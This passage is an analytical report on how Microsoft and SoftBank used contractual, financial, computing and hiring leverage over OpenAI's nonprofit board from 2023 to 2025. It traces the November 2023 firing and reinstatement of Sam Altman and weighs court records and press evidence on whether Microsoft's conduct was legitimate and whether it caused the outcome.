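# How Microsoft and SoftBank used their leverage over OpenAI's governance, 2023 to 2025: a moral assessment

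## OpenAI's nonprofit control and what Microsoft and SoftBank held

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015, and until October 2025 a nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation, including the commercial company later formed under it. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, its chief executive, and reinstated him within five days, after Microsoft had offered to hire him and any staff who left. In 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank arranged to invest up to $40 billion, but about half depended on OpenAI changing its financial structure, which also needed Microsoft's approval.

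Neither backer had a director on the board, but each had leverage, meaning the ability to influence another organisation's decisions through what it can give, withhold or offer to others, with or without a vote. Musk, who sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, argues that Microsoft protected its own interests at the expense of the nonprofit's purpose. The technology news site GeekWire reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at the trial in May 2026 that his company took an enormous risk on a lab nobody else would fund, and so helped to create one of the world's largest nonprofits. Judging between these accounts requires first knowing what OpenAI's rules allowed and what each backer held.

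### A board that owed investors nothing

Under its certificate of incorporation, filed with California's charity registry as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), OpenAI may not exist for anyone's private gain and holds its property irrevocably for charitable purposes. In *Musk v. Altman* (2026), a ruling in Musk's lawsuit, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers included the founders' reasons for creating OpenAI among the undisputed facts. They wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They also feared what AGI could do without constraints, and agreed that a foundation should own it.

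OpenAI later wrote a Charter, a statement of principles based on its stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity. In it, OpenAI declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, and humanity cannot go to court to enforce one. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that people at OpenAI understood the directors to also have the ordinary duties of a nonprofit board. In practice, the directors owed loyalty to the nonprofit and its purpose. Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted a standard legal reference work on who may sue to enforce a charitable trust. The list includes the attorney general or another public officer, a trustee, the donor who set up the trust, or someone else with a special interest in it, but does not mention investors in a subsidiary.

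OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 let the board remove any officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause. The directors were also the corporation's only "members", a role like that of shareholders in a company, and as members they could remove a fellow director without cause.

The notice rules strengthened this power. A special board meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, and the board could act without a meeting only if all directors consented in writing. Members, however, could act without a meeting or prior notice if a bare majority signed. A majority of directors could therefore remove their opponents from the board in writing and then dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent, without telling anyone else beforehand. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* names the six directors of November 2023: Altman,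 Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Four of the six were enough, and the last four acted together.

The 2016 text may no longer have applied in 2023. It limited the board to seven people, but OpenAI announced eight directors in March 2019, so the directors had probably amended at least that clause by then. The power to act by majority seems to have remained, since the four used it.

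### The capped-profit company of 2019

Donations did not cover the cost of OpenAI's research. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, had taken more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 two years earlier. OpenAI wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that by 2019 it expected to need about $10 billion.

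In March 2019 it therefore created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could each earn a return up to a limit negotiated in advance, and anything above those limits went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into the new company in exchange for a stake priced by an independent valuer. From then on, the board's power over the mission came mostly from its control of this company.

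OpenAI (2019) explained how the nonprofit would keep control of that business. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in it at any time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including any payout. The paperwork investors signed opened with a large purple box warning them that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Four years later, the warning still appeared at the top of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for one of the entities through which people held a share of OpenAI's profits. The agreement stated that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try.

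The precautions helped OpenAI keep a promise that investors with a vote would have had good reason to block. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. In 2019, OpenAI said it would merge with such a rival even if investors then received nothing. In *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023), Karen Brenner of New York University's business school similarly interpreted the structure as limiting the financial upside and keeping close control over the technology's social effects.

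OpenAI's chain of control grew longer over the years. By September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit owned a company that controlled the for-profit side, and a holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors. That holding company owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the successor to the 2019 partnership. Microsoft held its minority economic interest in OpenAI Global, three steps below the board.

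### What Microsoft paid and what it received

Microsoft had supplied discounted computing to OpenAI since 2016, and its executives knew that OpenAI was a nonprofit. An internal slide deck from that year described it as having no need to generate a financial return. When Altman told Microsoft in March 2018 that he planned a commercial venture, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether the big donors knew. Microsoft went on to invest three times, and *Musk v. Altman* sets out the terms as follows.

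| Date | Invested | Limit on Microsoft's return | Limit as a multiple | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | Exclusive supply of cloud computing; a one-year exclusive licence to commercialise one model |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | More supercomputers to build; wider commercial rights |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 | More supercomputers to build; wider intellectual property rights |

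Microsoft added $750 million in late 2024. It never had a director on the board, though after November 2023 it had a non-voting observer there for less than a year.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in an email of 14 July 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, that the cap on investors' returns was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She noted that the real money would come from selling OpenAI cloud computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and no cap applied to those sales. The limit for the whole partnership was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would get none of the surplus until investors had received that much.

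Her remark was fair in 2019, when a twentyfold return on a research lab looked remote, but it was less fair by 2025. In October of that year OpenAI replaced the capped shares with ordinary equity, a step known as the recapitalization. OpenAI's *Our structure* values the nonprofit's 26% of the new company at about $130 billion, so Microsoft's 27% was worth about $135 billion. The caps on Microsoft's three investments, after the first annual increase, came to about $104 billion. A market price is not directly comparable to a ceiling on payouts, but the caps had come within reach.

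In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the company's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on its cumulative $13 billion investment. At the trial, Musk's lawyer presented the memo to Nadella as a measure of what Microsoft stood to gain. The three caps add up to $92 billion, so the figure is best read as the most Microsoft could receive at the starting terms. Nadella confirmed the numbers but said the return could just as easily have been zero. GeekWire reported that the 20% annual increase could roughly double the total within four years. By the judge's account, the increase applied only to the 2023 investment, so four compounding increases would lift the total to about $156 billion.

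### The approval right

Microsoft's strongest formal power came from the 2019 partnership agreement. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in money and mostly stay out of management. The nonprofit was the general partner, with investors and employees as limited partners.

The general partner decided most matters alone, but it needed the limited partners' consent for a set of "Major Decisions". GeekWire, citing an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, lists these as changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Consent required a majority, measured by money contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of all contributions, so it could give or withhold the limited partners' consent by itself.

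Microsoft could use this approval right to block a change in OpenAI's structure but not to order one. The reported list of decisions it covered does not include choosing directors or dismissing a chief executive, so the right gave Microsoft no say in Altman's removal. The memo predates the signing of the investment by about a month, so on its own it would be weaker evidence of the final terms. But Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, confirmed in a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) that the right covered the 2025 conversion. He also testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights", which is compatible with the approval right because a veto over a short list of decisions is not a vote on the board.

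The list fits poorly with OpenAI's promises. In March 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a safety-conscious rival at its investors' expense, and four months later it gave its largest investor a veto over mergers. OpenAI could have pointed to the purple box and argued that the Charter came first. It is unclear which clause would have prevailed in a dispute.

### SoftBank's late arrival

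SoftBank first invested in OpenAI five years after Microsoft. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), it had invested $2.2 billion through its Vision Fund 2 since September 2024, about a sixth of what Microsoft had put in by 2023. SoftBank called OpenAI its most important partner and the one closest to AGI. The agreement of 31 March 2025 made SoftBank the main source of OpenAI's new money, with a first payment planned for April and a larger one for December. The December payment would be reduced unless OpenAI completed the recapitalization, and this funding condition is the part of SoftBank's conduct that needs judging.

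Plans to loosen the nonprofit's control predated SoftBank's investment. In February 2022, Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI. One of its objectives was to remove the nonprofit from formal control, to reduce a legal risk about private benefit from a charity. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote to the attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because its structure offered them no ordinary equity. OpenAI was arguing for the change, but SoftBank's published terms support the letter's further claim that the money OpenAI did secure came with conditions about its structure.

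### Four kinds of leverage

Contract rights are the most visible kind of leverage. Microsoft had its approval right, its exclusive position as cloud supplier and its licences, all of which a court could enforce. OpenAI had agreed to these rights in advance, and they covered only what the contracts specified. The nonprofit board also had a contract right against Microsoft. Under the terms in force until 2025, Microsoft would lose access to future models if the board declared that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

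A prospective investor can influence a company before any contract exists and without a board seat. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, noted in 2022 that the goal people cited most inside the company was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had called the target important for Microsoft's continued investment, and he had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed it to justify a next round of up to $10 billion. This evidence is indirect, since it consists of Murati's notes and testimony about what Altman said Microsoft thought. OpenAI later expanded its sales staff and its business with companies, which fits this account.

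Outsiders first noticed the leverage that came from computing supply. Jeremy Kahn argued in Fortune (2023) that by taking most of its cash and computing power from Microsoft, OpenAI was in effect handing over control, whatever its governance documents provided. OpenAI told the attorney general that Microsoft had never controlled it and that the two had negotiated at arm's length. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, looked into the question and in 2025 did not find that Microsoft had moved from "material influence" to actual control of OpenAI. The law firm Macfarlanes summarises the finding as a high degree of influence. It also quotes the regulator's view that a recent development might reduce Microsoft's ability to use computing supply as pressure, which presupposes that Microsoft had that ability. But the regulator was applying a test from merger law, and a backer can have a great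 deal of leverage without meeting it.

Using that supply to pressure OpenAI would have hurt Microsoft. Microsoft had contracted to provide the computing, so withholding it might have breached the contract. Nadella also testified that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" by leaving most of the core development to it.

A company could hire OpenAI's staff away without any contract with OpenAI. The board controlled the company, its models and its name, but any employee could resign. Apart from conviction, equity they had not yet earned kept them there. Under the Aestas agreement, a member's interest vested over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest in monthly instalments. OpenAI could require members who left its employment to withdraw, which cancelled whatever had not vested. A rival who wanted the whole staff would have to make up that loss, and few companies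 could. In November 2023 Microsoft put the cost at roughly $25 billion, a figure Nadella later confirmed in a deposition. Microsoft already had the computing power and licences to OpenAI's technology, so staff who moved there could have resumed much of their work. But employees decided for themselves whether to leave, which complicates any claim that Microsoft alone moved the board.

### How far to trust the record

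Most of what is known about these dealings comes from Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire went through more than 200 documents and warned that the latest batch was a partial record, which Musk's side had selected to support his claims. Hood's remark about the caps and Nadella's text messages are still good evidence of what their writers thought at the time, but messages pointing the other way may be missing. Some exhibits are also ambiguous. Notes of a Microsoft meeting in October 2020 contain the phrase "we are effectively owning", and Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the object was "presumably" OpenAI. Her list of undisputed facts is the most reliable material available, because neither side contested it.

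Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, but nearly all of them had money, a reputation or a legal defence at stake, so their testimony deserves most weight where it hurts them. Nadella conceded under cross-examination that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants or research it had produced, which weakened his portrayal of it as a great charity.

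Press reports from November 2023 often relied on unnamed sources, and details later changed. Confino repeated an Axios report that Nadella learned of the dismissal a minute before the public did. According to later court documents, Murati called to warn Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Where the press reports and the documents conflict, the documents are more reliable.

On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims after about two hours because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits (Fortune, 2026). According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided a breach of the charity's trust. The verdict therefore does not establish whether Microsoft acted wrongly.

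This report first assesses what Microsoft did in the five days of November 2023, whether its offer changed the outcome, and whether the pressure was legitimate. It then assesses SoftBank's funding condition and Microsoft's use of its approval right in 2025, the effect of both episodes on safety oversight at OpenAI, and how much responsibility each of those involved bears.

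## What Microsoft did between 17 and 22 November 2023

In the five days after the nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft's executives publicly backed the board's interim chief executive, lobbied for Altman's return, prepared a company to house him, hired him, promised jobs to his colleagues and advised him on who should sit on the next board. These steps should be considered separately, because someone could defend the hiring and still object to the advice on directors. It also matters which steps the directors and the public could see at the time. Clock times below are Pacific.

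### The board's reasons

The board's only public explanation was that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors and that they had lost confidence in him (The Inquirer, 2023). They refused to give examples, and people close to them later said the directors felt bound by confidentiality. Most of the details emerged years later in testimony under oath.

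Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who removed Altman, supplied much of the material against him. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of his testimony of 1 October 2025. He said he had sent a 52-page memo to the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, after they asked him for supporting screenshots. The first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs" and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected him to make the discussions disappear, and he sent it as a self-deleting email because he feared a leak.

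Sutskever also conceded weaknesses in the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He repeated her account that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and Sutskever never checked with Lightcap. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the DSB, the board that reviewed new models for safety. Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in question, had gone through the review. He called the removal process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. These admissions weaken his earlier case, but they concern how he gathered the evidence, and he told a lawyer that he had since learned no facts that changed his view.

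Toner and McCauley had grounds for removing Altman that did not depend on the memo. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote Toner's testimony that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior", not a single cause, and that the pattern concerned his honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight. According to GeekWire, both women testified that they learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on social media. Altman called the launch a "research preview" of existing technology and acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the board about it.

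Another complaint involved Microsoft. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Microsoft could have checked this against its own records if the directors had raised it in November 2023.

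The directors were therefore complaining that they could not rely on what Altman told them. They had not accused him of a particular crime or pointed to a particular dangerous product. This helps explain a memo that Lightcap sent to staff the day after the firing, after speaking with the board. He wrote that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial or safety practices, and called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", as Bloomberg reported in an article carried by The Edge Singapore. The memo reassured people, but it ruled out less than it seemed to, because a director who receives false information about safety approvals has a safety problem even if the underlying practices are sound.

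Microsoft's leaders had settled on a more personal explanation by Sunday morning. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote to Satya Nadella and other executives at 7:31 a.m. on 19 November with their "best understanding". He began by saying that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam, over a variety of issues". *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) includes the opening of the message.

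### Friday: a few minutes' warning

The board told Murati on the evening of Thursday 16 November that it would make her interim chief executive. On Friday she called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon that he was fired. Scott wrote that weekend that she had "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". OpenAI announced the firing immediately. Nadella then called D'Angelo, who told him little that wasn't in the announcement.

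The directors probably kept the warning short on purpose. People familiar with their discussions said the directors were sure Altman would do all he could to undermine them once he knew, which matches Sutskever's reason for hiding the memo. Microsoft had no right to notice under OpenAI's rules. The drawback of the secrecy was that Microsoft, which supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing power, had to respond before hearing any argument for the decision.

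Staff began leaving before Microsoft offered anyone a job. The board had also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director, and he resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, resigned the same night with a few other researchers. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would quit too.

Microsoft first responded publicly by supporting OpenAI's new leadership. On 17 November, Nadella wrote that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need" and remained committed to the partnership, "and to Mira and the team" (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*). The statement addressed customers and shareholders as much as OpenAI. Fortune (2026) describes Nadella as scrambling to reassure investors publicly about access to the technology while working with Altman, mostly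 in private, to press the board to reverse itself.

According to an insider who spoke to the press within weeks, Microsoft's executives outlined three options on a video call that Friday. They would support Murati and try to learn why the board had acted. If that failed, they would use Microsoft's leverage to restore Altman and replace directors. As a last resort, they would hire Altman and his best colleagues and rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft.

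### Saturday: a subsidiary in reserve

By Saturday 18 November Microsoft had moved on to the second plan. *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023) cited Bloomberg's report that Microsoft was working to reinstate Altman alongside the investment firms Thrive Capital and Tiger Global. That evening Fortune (2023) described "a pressure campaign from angry OpenAI investors". Readers could therefore learn at the time that Microsoft was lobbying, though only from unnamed sources.

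They could not know that Microsoft was also preparing the third plan. Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 a.m. to ask whether he was free. Altman was on a call with the board, and Nadella replied, "Call when done. I have one idea." It is unclear what the idea was. At 8:25 p.m. Nadella forwarded Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the paperwork for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for Responsible Artificial Intelligence), and could file it as soon as Washington's Secretary of State opened on Monday morning. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the company and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". He added that it was "ready to go if that's the direction we need to head". Altman answered "kk".

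Smith's wording was conditional, and on Saturday night the subsidiary was still only a contingency plan. But Altman knew, more than 24 hours before his talks with the board collapsed, that the largest company in the field would fund a new laboratory for him. None of the published messages suggests that the directors had been told. If they did not know, the subsidiary could not have frightened them on Saturday, but it could still have led Altman to demand tougher terms.

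Microsoft's $25 billion estimate for absorbing OpenAI's staff was part of the same planning, although its date is uncertain. It came to about $32 million for each of some 770 people. The total was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019, and more than a quarter of the $86 billion valuation at which employees had been about to sell shares. Microsoft would have had little reason to work out the figure if it had only been bluffing. But the figure was an estimate, not a budget, and Microsoft never had to pay it.

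### Sunday night: the public hiring

Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft kept lobbying for Altman's reinstatement until late on Sunday 19 November. That evening the directors rejected his return and named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. A few hours later Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new advanced AI research team, with whatever resources they needed.

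In the announcement, Nadella also wrote that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI and looked forward to getting to know Shear and the new leadership. Taken literally, Microsoft was offering to work with the board's new appointee and to employ the man the board had just dismissed. These promises were compatible in principle, but the more of OpenAI's staff who followed Altman, the fewer people Shear would have left to lead.

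Nadella described the hiring of Altman as settled. Altman treated it that way too, writing two days later that he had decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft because "it was clear that was the best path for me and the team". Nadella testified that hiring Altman was not his preferred outcome, and his reasons bear on whether Microsoft's pressure was legitimate.

Microsoft dates this announcement 19 November, while Fortune (2023), using east coast time, placed the apparent end of the saga at about 3 a.m. on Monday 20 November. These are the same night in two time zones. The difference matters in establishing that the employee letter came after the offer.

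### Monday: the employee letter

The letter of 20 November began circulating within hours, and 745 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. The signatories told the directors that the way they had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had endangered the company's work and mission. They complained that the board, despite many requests, had never given written evidence for its allegations, and that it had replaced Murati within two days against the company's interests. They wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees".

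The signatories then wrote that they might resign and join "the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary" under Altman and Brockman, and that Microsoft had assured them of positions for all OpenAI employees. They threatened to leave imminently unless every director resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. For the new directors, they suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had sat on OpenAI's board.

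They also alleged that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever largely confirmed this in his deposition. He recalled a meeting at which the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and said this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied to the effect that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was wrong then.

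Sutskever himself signed the letter. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he "deeply regrets" his part and had threatened to quit unless the board resigned. He testified in 2026 that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had not called for the board to resign.

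Shear promised to hire an independent investigator. Altman posted that his and Nadella's top priority was to ensure that OpenAI "continues to thrive". Text messages that surfaced later show that Altman had suggested "to save openai" and Nadella supplied the milder phrase. They were coordinating their public statements while Altman was still in dispute with the board and Nadella was publicly committed to working with Shear, OpenAI's new chief executive.

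### One offer or several

Fortune (2023) credited Nadella with making the directors give in by offering a "blanket job guarantee" to the whole staff. That summary merges acts that different people carried out on different days.

On Saturday Microsoft privately told Altman that it could set up a subsidiary. Late on Sunday it publicly announced jobs for Altman, Brockman and unnamed colleagues. By the time employees signed the letter on Monday, it had privately assured them that there was room for everyone. People familiar with the assurances told reporters that these were verbal and not fixed. Nadella then told the journalist Kara Swisher, on a podcast released the same day, that Microsoft would "definitely have a place for all AI talent". Scott went furthest, writing on X after seeing the letter that OpenAI's staff had a role at Microsoft "that matches your compensation" if they needed one.

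The public promise to match everyone's pay therefore came after the letter, so it cannot have prompted employees to start signing. The private assurance could have, since the signatories cited it. Their wording also suggests private contact, because the letter referred to a "subsidiary" while Nadella's Sunday announcement described a "team", though they may have picked up the word from press coverage.

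The exhibits released in 2026 also show that Microsoft was more prepared than it had appeared. Reports from the time fairly described the announcement of the hiring as a last-minute rescue before the stock market opened, but Microsoft had the subsidiary's papers ready the night before. The job promises have been described as merely verbal, and no contracts with ordinary employees have come to light, but Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring all of them.

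Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also tried to recruit OpenAI's staff, publicly offering to match the pay of any employee who sent him a CV. Microsoft's advantage over Salesforce, besides its computing power and licences, was that it had already hired Altman.

### Money and computing power

Some accounts hold that Microsoft threatened to cut OpenAI off. Press reports over the weekend, citing unnamed sources, said investors hoped to use computing credits, among other means, against the board. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, explained why such a threat would have worked. Microsoft had delivered only a fraction of the money it had committed, according to a report in Semafor. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 and could not easily move to another cloud provider during a worldwide shortage of AI chips. Kahn wrote that Nadella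 "could threaten" to suspend both computing power and the next instalment of cash. OpenAI might have had a legal claim, but Microsoft could have done serious damage before any court intervened.

This was an analysis of what Microsoft could do, and Kahn did not report that Microsoft had done it. The best evidence that executives considered it is one anonymous insider's account of the Friday call. According to the insider, the leverage in the second plan included the billions that Microsoft had pledged but not yet paid.

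The evidence against an actual threat is stronger. Nadella promised to continue the partnership on 17 November and again on 19 November. Lightcap told staff in a memo on 18 November that Microsoft "remains fully committed" as an investor. None of the published messages between Microsoft and Altman mentions withholding credits or cash, and Musk's lawyers had good reason to include any that did. A threat made by telephone would not appear in these messages, though. On present evidence, Microsoft considered this leverage but did not openly use it, although the directors could have read about it in Kahn's article.

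Other investors went further in using their money as leverage. Thrive, which was about to lead the purchase of employees' shares at the $86 billion valuation, put the deal on hold within hours of the firing and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. This threatened the payouts of the employees who later signed the letter. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reported on Monday, citing unnamed sources, that some venture capital firms had also considered suing.

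The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that Altman asked Nadella for billions more in the autumn of 2023. Nadella seemed open to it at first, but the firing left him "shocked and concerned" and he changed his mind. This is sometimes mistaken for evidence of a threat, but his decision concerned new investment after Altman's return, so it could not have put pressure on the directors who dismissed him.

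### Tuesday: vetting the next board

On Tuesday 21 November Altman was negotiating his return with the remaining directors through Shear. That morning he messaged Nadella and Scott with a "positive update, ish", and he later said that a five-member board looked likely. Nadella asked whether it would still be Larry Summers, another person and "you three". The word "still" suggests that they had discussed the board before. Altman replied that Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was confirmed and that the other places were open. He then asked whether a particular candidate would "be ok with you", and Nadella answered "No".

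The version released in January 2026 hid most of the names. Nadella's testimony in May led to the release of a fuller copy, and GeekWire identified the people Microsoft's executives had discussed. Besides Summers, these were the most important cases.

| Candidate | Who raised the name | Microsoft's response | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Unclear | Scott: "strong no", then "Strong strong no"; Nadella also objected | Never joined |
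| Bing Gordon, venture investor and Amazon director for 14 years | Scott | Nadella objected | Never joined |
| Belinda Johnson, former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Unclear | Scott called her "great"; Nadella liked the message | Never joined |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | In favour | Joined in March 2024 |

Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. This is the clearest evidence that Microsoft's commercial interest played a part in choosing the people who would control a charity. An ordinary corporate partner might reasonably worry about confidential information reaching a rival, but Gordon had already left Amazon's board, and it was up to OpenAI's directors to decide whether his remaining ties were a conflict.

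Smith objected to Summers for a different reason. He told Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry", whom he described as smart "but so mercurial", and called the choice too risky. He was worried about the risk to Altman, whom the new directors would have to supervise as chief executive and whose conduct they were about to investigate. Altman was unhappy too, but he had spoken with Summers and was willing to accept him. He asked whether the Microsoft executives could "live with it". Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night, and Altman sent the number.

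By then the planned board had shrunk to three people, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and Altman would be chief executive but not a director. At 2:38 p.m. Altman thanked the group for its "partnership and trust".

GeekWire described these exchanges as "something closer to a shadow veto". The phrase fits Greene and Gordon better than Summers, who joined over Smith's objection. The three Microsoft executives suggested at least eleven people, none of whom joined that week, and only Desmond-Hellmann joined later. Greene might not have been appointed even with Microsoft's approval, because the old directors had to accept the new ones. Nadella testified that Altman began the discussion and that the board could have ignored his views. Musk's lawyers argued that the thread proved how much influence Microsoft had without any formal role.

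The messages prove less than either side wanted, but they show that Altman, whom the board had dismissed, consulted Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, about who should replace the directors, and treated its approval as necessary. The published thread shows no sign that the directors took part in that conversation. None of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella replied that he did not think safety had been the problem.

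The redactions misled even careful reporters. In January GeekWire wrote that the hidden names belonged to people who were not chosen, which was true of the first board. In May it emerged that one of them was Desmond-Hellmann, who had by then been a director for two years.

Late on Tuesday, when it was already 22 November on the east coast, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board in exchange for terms that included an outside inquiry into Altman. All three later testified about why they agreed. Nadella publicly welcomed the changes as a "first essential step" towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". He had spent the day discussing who should provide that governance, but this did not become public for more than two years.

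### The observer seat

According to reports during the crisis, Microsoft was seeking a board seat, although Nadella said publicly that it did not want one. On 29 November OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting board observer, who could attend meetings and see what directors see. This gave Microsoft the advance warning it had lacked on 17 November and a closer view of decisions where its interests might differ from the nonprofit's.

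Britain's CMA began asking in December 2023 whether the partnership amounted to a merger, and competition authorities in the United States and the European Union also examined it. Commentators had expected the deal to increase Microsoft's influence without attracting regulators. In July 2024 Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board with immediate effect, after less than eight months. It told OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Leaving also removed one piece of evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, while several regulators were looking for such evidence.

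## Testing whether Microsoft's offer changed the outcome

Nadella announced the hiring of Altman and Brockman late on Sunday 19 November, and the board agreed to reinstate Altman about two days later. That sequence does not prove that the offer caused the reversal, because before the announcement staff had begun to resign, investors were lobbying, and the directors had discussed Altman's return. Critics can fault Microsoft for what it attempted, but it shares responsibility for the reversal only if its conduct helped cause it.

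In the reversal, the board reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. Even if Altman would have returned anyway, Microsoft could have affected the directors' departure or how quickly the reversal happened.

### Two tests of causation

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Here, the question is whether the board would have held out if Microsoft had offered nothing. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. The but-for test implies, absurdly, that neither fire caused the damage.

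In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a remedy called the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act passes if some set of conditions that really existed was enough to produce the outcome with the act but not without it. Each fire passes, because one fire and a dry house are enough for the loss and a dry house alone is not. The but-for test is stricter because it requires the act to be necessary even when every other real condition, including the other fire, stays in place.

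The NESS test is easy to pass. If a motion needs six votes and gets nine, every yes vote counts as a cause, though no single vote decided the result. If Microsoft's offer passed the test, that would show that it helped produce the reversal, but not how much difference it made. An offer would still fail if it reached the directors only after they had decided to give way.

### Compared with what?

To say what would have happened "without the offer", one has to say what Microsoft would have done instead.

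Without Microsoft's offer, Altman and Brockman would probably have started a company. Nadella testified that the people leaving had begun "talking about creating a new company", which worried him (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Some staff would have followed Altman to the new company and others would have joined rivals.

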